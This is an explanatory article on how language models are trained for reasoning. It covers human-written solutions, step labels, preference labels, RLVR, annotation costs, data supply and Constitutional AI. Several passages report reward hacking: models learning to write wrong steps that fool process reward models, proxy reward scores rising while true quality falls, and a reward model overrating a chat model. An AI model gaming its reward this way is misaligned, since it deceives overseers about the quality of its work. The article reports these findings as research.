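# Human-annotated reasoning data and its limits: how language models are being trained on their own experience

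## What people supply when a language model is taught to reason

Human-annotated reasoning data is material that people write to teach a language model to solve problems. It includes worked solutions, correct answers and judgements about which of two responses is better. This material is slow and costly to produce, and since 2025 several researchers have argued that models should learn mainly from experience instead, meaning data that a model generates by attempting tasks and receiving results. How much time and money this would save depends on what people contribute to training.

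### Pretraining, the base model and chain of thought

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. In pretraining, engineers start from random weights and adjust them over trillions of tokens of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token actually came next. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximise as

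$$J_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, x for a text from the collection 𝒟, |x| for its length in tokens, and π_θ(x_t | x_<t) for the probability that the model gives to token number t after seeing all the tokens before it. The symbol 𝔼 means an average. Nobody has to label anything for this, or pair questions with answers, which is why the method scales so well. People did write most of the text, however.

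Pretraining produces a base model, the name for a model that has had no further training. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a list of dated news items and some facts about the calendar for 2009. A version of the model with further training gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

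Base models can do a good deal of reasoning if they are shown what form it should take. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. They put eight worked examples before each new problem, without changing the model's weights. Prompted this way, Google's PaLM 540B set the highest score at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, beating a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained specifically for the task.

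### One word problem, two ways of training

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person eats. The person who wrote the problem also wrote a solution. Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen cookies, or 8 × 12 = 96, so each person eats 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

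In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce that whole solution. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c^*,y^*) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(c^*, y^* \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the question, c* the human-written chain of thought in the dataset and y* the correct answer. The loss is minus the log-probability of c* and y* given x. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so taking the logarithm makes the loss a sum with one term per token. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by shifting probability towards the words the problem writer chose.

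Writing out the intermediate steps improves accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters (weights) to give the final answer directly, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But SFT trains the model to reproduce one particular solution. A pupil who wrote 4 × 24 = 96 and then divided by 16 would also be right, but the loss measures only the probability of the written solution, so a model that favoured the shorter route would score worse.

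Reinforcement learning (RL) makes responses that earn a higher reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, the reward depends on a check of the response and nobody grades the steps. Written in the same notation, the objective is

$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim \mathcal{D},\ (c,y) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(y, y^*)\right]$$

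The dataset no longer includes the human trace c*, only questions and answers. The model generates its own chain c and answer y, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. In the simplest case, the reward r is 1 if y matches the answer in the dataset and 0 otherwise, so the objective is the model's average chance of being right. If three in ten rollouts on Beth's problem end in the correct answer, 6, that problem contributes 0.3.

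A verifier is the procedure outside the model that checks the answer. For GSM8K, the *Tulu 3* program extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the answer key. For code, Lambert gives the example of a function that should compute Fibonacci numbers: the verifier runs it and tests, among other things, whether the tenth value is 55. (Cobbe and colleagues used the word differently, for a second neural network that they trained to estimate whether a solution was correct.)

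The training cycle, as Lambert describes it, is short. The developers sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the weights towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. Wang and colleagues show how closely this resembles SFT in its mathematics. Leaving aside scaling factors, the directions in which the two methods move the weights are

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c^*, y^* \mid x)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{RLVR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(y,y^*)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)\right]$$

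The expression ∇_θ log π_θ is the change in the model's parameters that would most increase the probability of a given text. SFT computes it for text from the dataset and multiplies it by 1. RLVR computes it for the model's own text and multiplies it by a number that depends on the verifier. Many implementations, including *Tulu 3*, also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, to protect the abilities it already has.

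The verifier checks only the final number. A rollout that reaches 96 by the shorter route earns full reward, which SFT could not give it. A rollout that adds the 4 batches to the 2 dozen also earns full reward, because the result happens to be the correct answer, 6. Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, which this check cannot detect.

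Each attempt also provides much less to learn from. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won but never which move lost the game. If every rollout on a problem fails or every one succeeds, the results don't show which attempts were better. According to Lambert, many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the main difficulty of RLVR as searching a very large space of responses in which success may be rare. RLVR saves people the labour of writing solutions, but it needs computation to generate attempts.

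### The six human inputs

People can supply six things for training a language model: pretraining text, tasks, reasoning traces, answers or checkers, preference judgements, and environments. An environment is the software or physical setting in which a model acts, with its tasks, tools and scoring.

| Human input | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The text behind the base model | The same text |
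| Tasks | The question about Beth | The question about Beth |
| Reasoning traces | The full worked solution | None |
| Answers or checkers | The number 6, as part of the solution | The number 6, and a rule for finding the model's answer |
| Preference judgements | None | None |
| Environments | None | Only the scoring program |

Preference judgements, in which a person marks one response as better than another, appear in neither column, though developers often use them at another stage of training.

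Only one row loses its human contribution altogether, and even that row can be misleading in practice. RLVR's objective required no reasoning traces, but traces had already shaped the *Tulu 3* models, which went through SFT and preference training first. Each GSM8K training prompt also included eight worked examples before the problem, to encourage the model to write out its steps. RLVR then raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6%, and left the 70-billion-parameter model's score at 93.5%. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, went further and applied the method directly to a base model.

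Some human contributions are harder to notice because nobody made them in order to teach a model to reason. Answering Beth's question requires knowing that a dozen is 12, which the question doesn't state. The problem writer included that fact in the solution, but under RLVR the model must already have learned it in pretraining. A human prior is any assumption or pattern that enters a model from human text, examples, judgements or design choices. Such priors may explain a good part of RLVR's success. Lambert reports that RL for reasoning seems to have become workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, and says that it makes behaviour that worked occasionally in the base model work reliably.

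Every training case that follows raises the same question about these six inputs: which did the researchers remove, and which did people still supply?

### Experience, synthetic data and context

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They distinguish it from artificial data produced by any fixed procedure, because they expect a learner to soon outgrow such a procedure, while experience changes as the learner gets stronger. Experience can still include people, as it does for a dog, which they say learns entirely from experience.

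Synthetic data is a much wider category. Lambert uses the term for any training data produced by another AI system, and says that such data has largely displaced human writing in SFT because strong models now produce better solutions in bulk than most people do. If a large model solves Beth's problem and a small one learns to copy the solution, the small model is still doing SFT, but on a trace written by a model instead of a person. The trace is not the small model's own experience, because the small model did not attempt the problem or receive a result.

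Thinking Machines points out that a student that copies a teacher sees only the situations the teacher gets into, so it gets no practice in recovering from mistakes the teacher never makes. Lambert cites a result from the older theory of imitation learning. If a learner errs at a rate ε on the teacher's examples, its total loss over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². Training on the situations the learner reaches can bring this down to εL. Lambert treats the result as an analogy, not a guarantee, for language models, whose outputs run to thousands of tokens.

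On-policy distillation falls between the two categories because the student learns from its own rollouts, but the feedback comes from another model rather than from the outcome of the task. A stronger teacher model scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. This can be very efficient. Thinking Machines quotes figures from the developers of Qwen3, a Chinese family of models, for a small model tested on a set of competition problems, AIME 2024. RL brought the model to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, and on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. However, the method requires a better teacher, and as Zhao and colleagues observe of distillation in general, the most advanced models have none.

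A model can also adapt without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, showed that including demonstrations in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, improved performance without changing the weights. The eight examples used by Wei and colleagues worked the same way. An agent can also keep notes on a failed attempt and read them before the next one. Silver and Sutton count adaptation as learning from experience whether it happens in the weights or in the context, the text available to the model as it runs.

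Notes in an outside store are easy to inspect or delete. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), once training has spread an experience across the weights, its influence is hard to locate and harder to remove, and repeated updates can erase older knowledge or make a temporary error permanent. Developers can combine stored notes with training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that RLVR can improve how agents use the experience they have retained. SFT and RLVR both change the weights, and the argument about human data mainly concerns this kind of learning.

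### Removed, or moved?

Learning from experience may move human input to another place rather than remove it. RLVR as it stood in 2025 no longer required researchers to collect reasoning traces, but it still relied on people to choose the questions and provide the answers. Zhao and colleagues expected that dependence to limit how far the method could grow. The reduction in human work is smaller still with GSM8K, since each answer in the key came with a written solution. Lambert's account of spending on human data also suggests a shift. Apart from preference judgements, developers now spend most of the money on writing prompts and on tasks hard enough to challenge the best models.

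Having people supply answers instead of worked solutions can still be very valuable. A human solution to Beth's problem gives a model one text to imitate, while developers can use the answer, 6, to score as many rollouts as they will pay for. Some of the *Tulu 3* trials used about 100,000 rollouts on 7,473 problems, or roughly 13 per answer. The human work per rollout falls as training grows, though the kind of work stays the same.

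*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) centres on this point, describing a ladder on which people move from judging individual responses towards setting up learning loops that need less of their continued attention. Even at the top of the ladder, people may still supply objectives, initial data, tools and environments. In each case, how many of the six inputs people supply is therefore a separate question from how often they have to supply them.

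## Human-written and human-checked reasoning: GSM8K, PRM800K and expert solutions

OpenAI published two datasets of reasoning that people wrote or checked. For GSM8K, in 2021, contractors wrote about 8,500 math problems with worked solutions. For PRM800K, in 2023, labellers judged about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model. Neither approach became the usual way to train reasoning, partly because human annotation is expensive and partly because people leave out some of their reasoning when they write up a solution.

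### GSM8K: people write the solutions

Cobbe and colleagues first hired freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace for contract work, to write a thousand problems and solutions. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then found workers to write the rest. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Writers had to explain their work as fully as they could, in their own style. GPT-3 produced seed questions, which writers could use, alter or ignore.

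Training on the solutions worked, but it required a lot of human-written data. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times more training data, or 750,000 problems, to solve 80% of the test problems. They warned that the trend was hard to extrapolate.

The researchers then had the fine-tuned model produce 100 solutions to each training problem. A program marked each solution by its final answer, and the researchers used the marks to train a network they called a verifier. At test time, the verifier picked the best of 100 new solutions to each problem. With its help, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed the fine-tuned model of 175 billion. This method turned about 7,500 human solutions into some 750,000 marked ones without anyone having to write or grade more.

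Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 instead of human writers to generate most of its data, both the problems and the solutions, which were written as short Python programs. Fine-tuning on this data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K. The researchers still used the original human dataset to train a verifier network, which raised their small models' scores above 80%.

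### PRM800K: people check the steps

Outcome supervision grades a solution by its final result, while process supervision grades every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on MATH, whose problems are much harder than GSM8K's. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line, and labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative.

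The instructions defined a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only easily verified computations. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. If x is the numerator, writing x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 would be positive because it is correct and makes progress. Repeating that equation in other words would be neutral. Going from 5x = 6x − 14 to x = 7 would be negative, because the answer is 14. In the main phase of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

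The researchers tried to use this labour carefully. In an early phase, labellers compared alternative steps and could write their own, but long, repetitive solutions took up much of their time. The researchers then switched to complete solutions and chose the most misleading ones, those with wrong answers that the current version of the grading network scored highly. In a smaller simulation, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as it was when solutions were picked at random.

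Labellers had to pass a 30-question test before starting the main phase, and they were given hidden check questions during it. The team collected 1,085,590 labels and dropped about a quarter, either because they belonged to quality checks or because the labeller could not finish the task. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The network that learned from these labels is a process reward model (PRM). It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a solution is the product of those probabilities:

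$$\text{score}(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(s_t \text{ is correct})$$

A ten-step solution with every step at 0.99 scores about 0.90. If one step falls to 0.2, the score drops to about 0.18, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to select one solution from many for each problem. The selected solution was correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the model's pretraining data, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when a network trained on final answers made the selection and 61.3% with a majority vote.

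This comparison was not quite fair, because the two networks had learned from different sets of solutions. A controlled comparison needed far more labels than the researchers could afford to buy from people, so they used the large PRM to label data for smaller networks. Even the best-known case for human step labels therefore relied on a model for much of the labelling. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data. The experiment also left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so it shows that step labels help to select good reasoning, which is a weaker result than showing that they help a model learn to produce it.

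### Why later training took another route

Researchers soon found ways to label steps without people. *MM-PRM* (2025), which calls manual labelling costly and hard to scale, describes a method that samples many continuations from each step and counts how many reach the known answer:

$$\hat p_t=\frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{\text{continuations sampled from step } t}$$

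If six of eight continuations reach the correct answer after one step and none do after the next, the second step probably contains an error. This estimate can be wrong, because a continuation may repair a mistake or reach the correct answer by luck, but it requires only an answer key and computation.

A second problem affects both automatic and human labels. A PRM is a trained network, which makes it much easier to fool than a program that compares the final answer with a key. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs bring back the weakness that RLVR had removed, because a model can learn to write steps that score well even when they are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues had seen an early sign of this. Their results improved as their verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400, and then got worse, apparently because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that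 could fool it.

In PRM800K, a model already wrote the reasoning traces, but people still supplied the tasks and answers and checked every step. Most RLVR removes the human step checks as well.

### Price

A rough calculation, with assumed times and wages, shows how costs grow with difficulty. Checking 75,000 solutions at 5 minutes each and $50 an hour would take 6,250 hours and cost about $310,000. Having experts write 100,000 olympiad solutions at 2 hours each and $100 an hour would take 200,000 hours and cost $20 million. The cost per solution rises from about $4 to $200 because harder problems need more time and better-paid people.

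Actual wages can be higher. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, cite pay of about $1 to $50 an hour for annotation work as of 2023. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, the olympiad example would cost $80 million.

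A leading AI company could pay that, but the money would buy only one set of written solutions, and research needs many variations. Lightman and colleagues had a large budget by academic standards and still could not test their main design choices with human labellers.

### Supply of qualified people

The 200,000 hours in the olympiad example equal a year of full-time work for 100 people. Few people can solve olympiad problems reliably, and most of them have other commitments, so money alone may not be enough to get the solutions quickly.

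The evidence for a shortage of experts is mostly indirect. High advertised pay suggests one, as does the growth of Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and researchers with doctorates to train and evaluate models. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Foody runs Mercor and has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because once a model handles ordinary problems, only people with rarer skills can find its mistakes.

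### Errors and disagreement

Careful checking can make simple answers quite reliable. For GSM8K, workers other than the writer re-solved each problem, and the team repaired or discarded any problem on which the answers differed. In a second round on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. By contrast, Cobbe and colleagues cite an audit of MathQA, a corrected version of an earlier dataset, that found inconsistencies in around 30% of the data.

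Steps are harder to judge than answers. A reader may reasonably disagree with a label when it covers whether a step is useful and not just whether it is true. To join the main phase of PRM800K, labellers needed to match the researchers' labels on only 75% of the test questions.

*PRO-Step* (2026) shows the difference in systems that search for documents before answering. The researchers had leading models audit another model's step labels, and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, though the figure for reasoning steps is imprecise because they made up only a tenth of the audit. When the researchers labelled 50 examples themselves, they agreed with the model's labels 84% of the time.

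In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which applies step grading to software testing, people inspected 450 labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. Both audits covered labels that people did not write, so they do not measure how often two human experts would disagree, but they suggest that automatic labelling has not removed the problem.

### The annotator's own skill

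The argument that human data limits what a model can learn is that people cannot write solutions to problems they cannot solve, or reliably grade steps they do not understand. PRM800K offers some support for this. Its labellers saw the correct final answer, though not a reference solution, because the answer could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. They would not have that help on a problem nobody has solved.

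The limit of human ability is probably higher for checking solutions than for writing them, because recognising a good solution is usually easier than finding one. The PRM often picked correct solutions to problems that the model solved in only a few percent of its attempts. But neither dataset tested the limit directly, because GSM8K's problems were easy for the people who wrote them and the MATH problems used in PRM800K came with answers.

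### Fifty human solutions and fifty model traces

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) found that skilled people can also fall short for a different reason. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, they took 50 competition problems from an online mathematics forum and asked former competitors, now students, professors and engineers, to write detailed solutions. They also collected one correct solution to each problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained to produce long chains of thought, and fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B separately on each set.

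The test consisted of 256 problems from recent American competitions, with 64 attempts at each. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and the last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote among all 64.

| Training data | Examples | Pass@1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
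| Fourth version after editing by a model | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions from a model without reasoning training | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Traces from the reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger mathematics model without reasoning training, scored 11.7% and 16.1%. Only the reasoning model's traces raised the base model's score clearly above that, and 20 of them were enough to reach 17.1%.

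The human solutions were long, often more detailed than a textbook's. But people generally write a solution after they have found it, to convince a reader. One of the 50 problems asks for all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². The answer is a set of three formulas, and anyone can confirm by substitution that they satisfy the equation. The formulas don't show how someone would think of them, or which approaches failed first. Polished solutions consist of one correct step after another, so a model trained on them gets little practice in noticing that an approach has failed and trying another.

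Du and colleagues tried to restore the missing material in three further versions, but none improved the results. In the second version, the volunteers added headings such as "But wait..." to mark an obstacle. In the third, they began with special cases. In the fourth, they arranged the steps in the order someone might discover them.

Removing phrases like "but wait" from the model's traces barely changed the score (18.7%), and fifty traces that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones (21.2%). So neither these phrases nor correct answers explain the gain. Du and colleagues suspect that the structure of the reasoning and a consistent style both matter, since the human solutions came from several people who each wrote differently. The gain after a model edited the human solutions fits that explanation.

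The experiment is small and may be biased, because QwQ and the base model belong to the same family, and QwQ's traces may have been easier for the base model to learn from than any human's prose. Smaller Qwen models gained nothing even from QwQ's traces. Du and colleagues remain hopeful about carefully edited human data, but their result counts against the idea that it would be enough for skilled people to write more. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 raised a related objection to human traces.

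Human-written and model-written explanations give more similar results when they are used in the prompt rather than for training. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that explanations written by another model were competitive with human ones on the classification tasks where both were available. On mathematics, the effect of explanations depended on the model being prompted and on who or what had written them.

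In the experiment by Du and colleagues, QwQ replaced people only as the source of the reasoning traces. People still supplied the problems and the answers that the researchers used to filter its attempts.

### Paying for the text, and running out of it

Pretraining text is by far the largest human input, and developers have mostly paid nothing for it. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

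$$\text{cost in dollars}=\frac{\text{number of words}}{30\times 60}\times 3.85$$

A 70,000-word novel would cost about $150, and 10 trillion words about $21 billion. For most models, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. At three of the ten companies examined, the text would cost more than a year's revenue.

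These wages and speeds are deliberately low. By the same formula, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, while its fifteenth edition cost $32 million. But nobody would pay to recreate every forum post and advertisement on the web, so the total is a better measure of the labour in the data than of its likely market price. Kandpal and Raffel use the total to argue that developers owe compensation to the people who wrote the text. It also indicates how much human work remains in a model that later trains on its own experience.

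The supply of new text is limited too. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock from the size of Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, about 250 billion pages come to roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion. They then removed low-quality text and allowed for using the same text several times. The revised paper (2024) put the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

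Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that pace they would reach about 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. The forecast was therefore that models would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The first version of the forecast, made before researchers learned to get more from the data they had, was that high-quality text would run out by 2026 (Fortune, 2024).

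The end of 2026 is at the early end of the revised range. Elon Musk has said that AI has already exhausted human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects this view, noting that developers have built almost all of these models on data from the public web. The forecast likewise counts only public text, and assumes that training sets keep growing at their past rate.

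Access to data may become a problem before the total supply does. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a web where owners increasingly attach conditions to the use of their information. AI companies have also turned to print. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report published by 钛媒体 in July 2026, describes orders for 1,000 to a million used books at a time. The shortage also differs by language. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

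### Spending on experts keeps growing

Companies that sell human expertise are growing fast, which suggests that models still need people. Vinn and Hu (2025) reported 2024 revenue of over $1 billion for Surge AI, which helped build GSM8K, and $870 million for its competitor Scale AI. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion.

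Mercor has grown faster still. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion by the end of October 2026. These figures count everything customers pay, before Mercor pays its experts. In November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

Most of this money comes from the companies that build the models. In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 茄子 (2026) says Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on. Mercor passed roughly two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors.

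The revenue figures do not show how much developers spent on written solutions. Mercor's experts spend much of their time evaluating models' answers, and the company also sells tests of what models can do. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs training environments, which have their own costs. The spending is strong evidence that developers still need skilled people, but it is at least as consistent with the shift towards prompts and tasks that Lambert described as with continued demand for human reasoning traces.

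## Human preference labels and their replacement by AI feedback

An answer key can grade the problem about Beth's cookies, but most requests to a chatbot, such as for a summary or advice, have no single correct answer. Developers therefore ask people which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these preference labels into a reward. Since 2022, researchers have used language models for much of this judging, but people still decide what the models should look for.

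### InstructGPT and the Bradley-Terry formula

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test. The contractors first wrote example responses, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise preference labels.

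The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to preferences:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller prefers A. If A scores 4 instead, the chance is 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the labeller's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

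In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The researchers then trained it with RL, using the reward model's scores as the reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model it started from. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

### Why the labels are hard to scale

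InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers chose independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picks the more popular response about 84% of the time. Even a perfect predictor of the popular choice would then be wrong about one label in six. Having several people label each pair reduces this noise but multiplies the cost.

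Some judgements were also too difficult for the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues at first had them mark whether responses were potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The labellers usually had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that annotators' skill may also limit the quality of preference labels, though their experiments did not measure this.

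Labels go out of date too. A reward model learns from responses by an early version of the language model, and as RL changes the language model, its responses resemble those examples less and less. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the reward model as becoming "stale". Developers can collect new labels and train a new reward model, but this takes time.

Developers' aims can also change after they collect labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI* that crowdworkers at Anthropic had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The researchers later wanted the model to explain its objections, but many of their existing labels favoured evasion.

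### What happens when a model optimises the score too far

Like a PRM, a reward model can give a bad response a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this error grows. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

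At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. For RL, this curve fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the initial model. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score is 1 at d = 1, peaks at 1.36 at d = 2.7, and falls back to 0 by d = 7.4.

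The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, the method Cobbe and colleagues had used when their verifier picked one solution from 100. The curve for best-of-n was d(α − βd). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the initial model, like the one in InstructGPT, worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

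Some newer methods train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same RL curve fits these methods too, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the quantity of preference data to the law, and their version fitted closely when the gold model had 70 billion parameters. In all of these studies, however, another model stood in for human judges.

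Meta saw a similar failure with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, an unusually high rate, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a live test, one measure of user engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

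### Constitutional AI: principles in place of harm labels

Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harmfulness with a list of 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wi-fi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite the reply. In the new version, the model objected that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this process four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

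The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each prompt. The researchers gave both to a feedback model as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. They used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as the preference label. As in ordinary RLHF, they then trained a reward model on the labels and used it for RL.

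Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was biased towards the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer explanations to evasions, while the older model had learned from labels that rewarded evasion. But it also shows an advantage of written principles, since rewriting 16 of them is much faster than collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

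People still judged the model's outputs, and used those judgements to revise the principles. When too much training made the model harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

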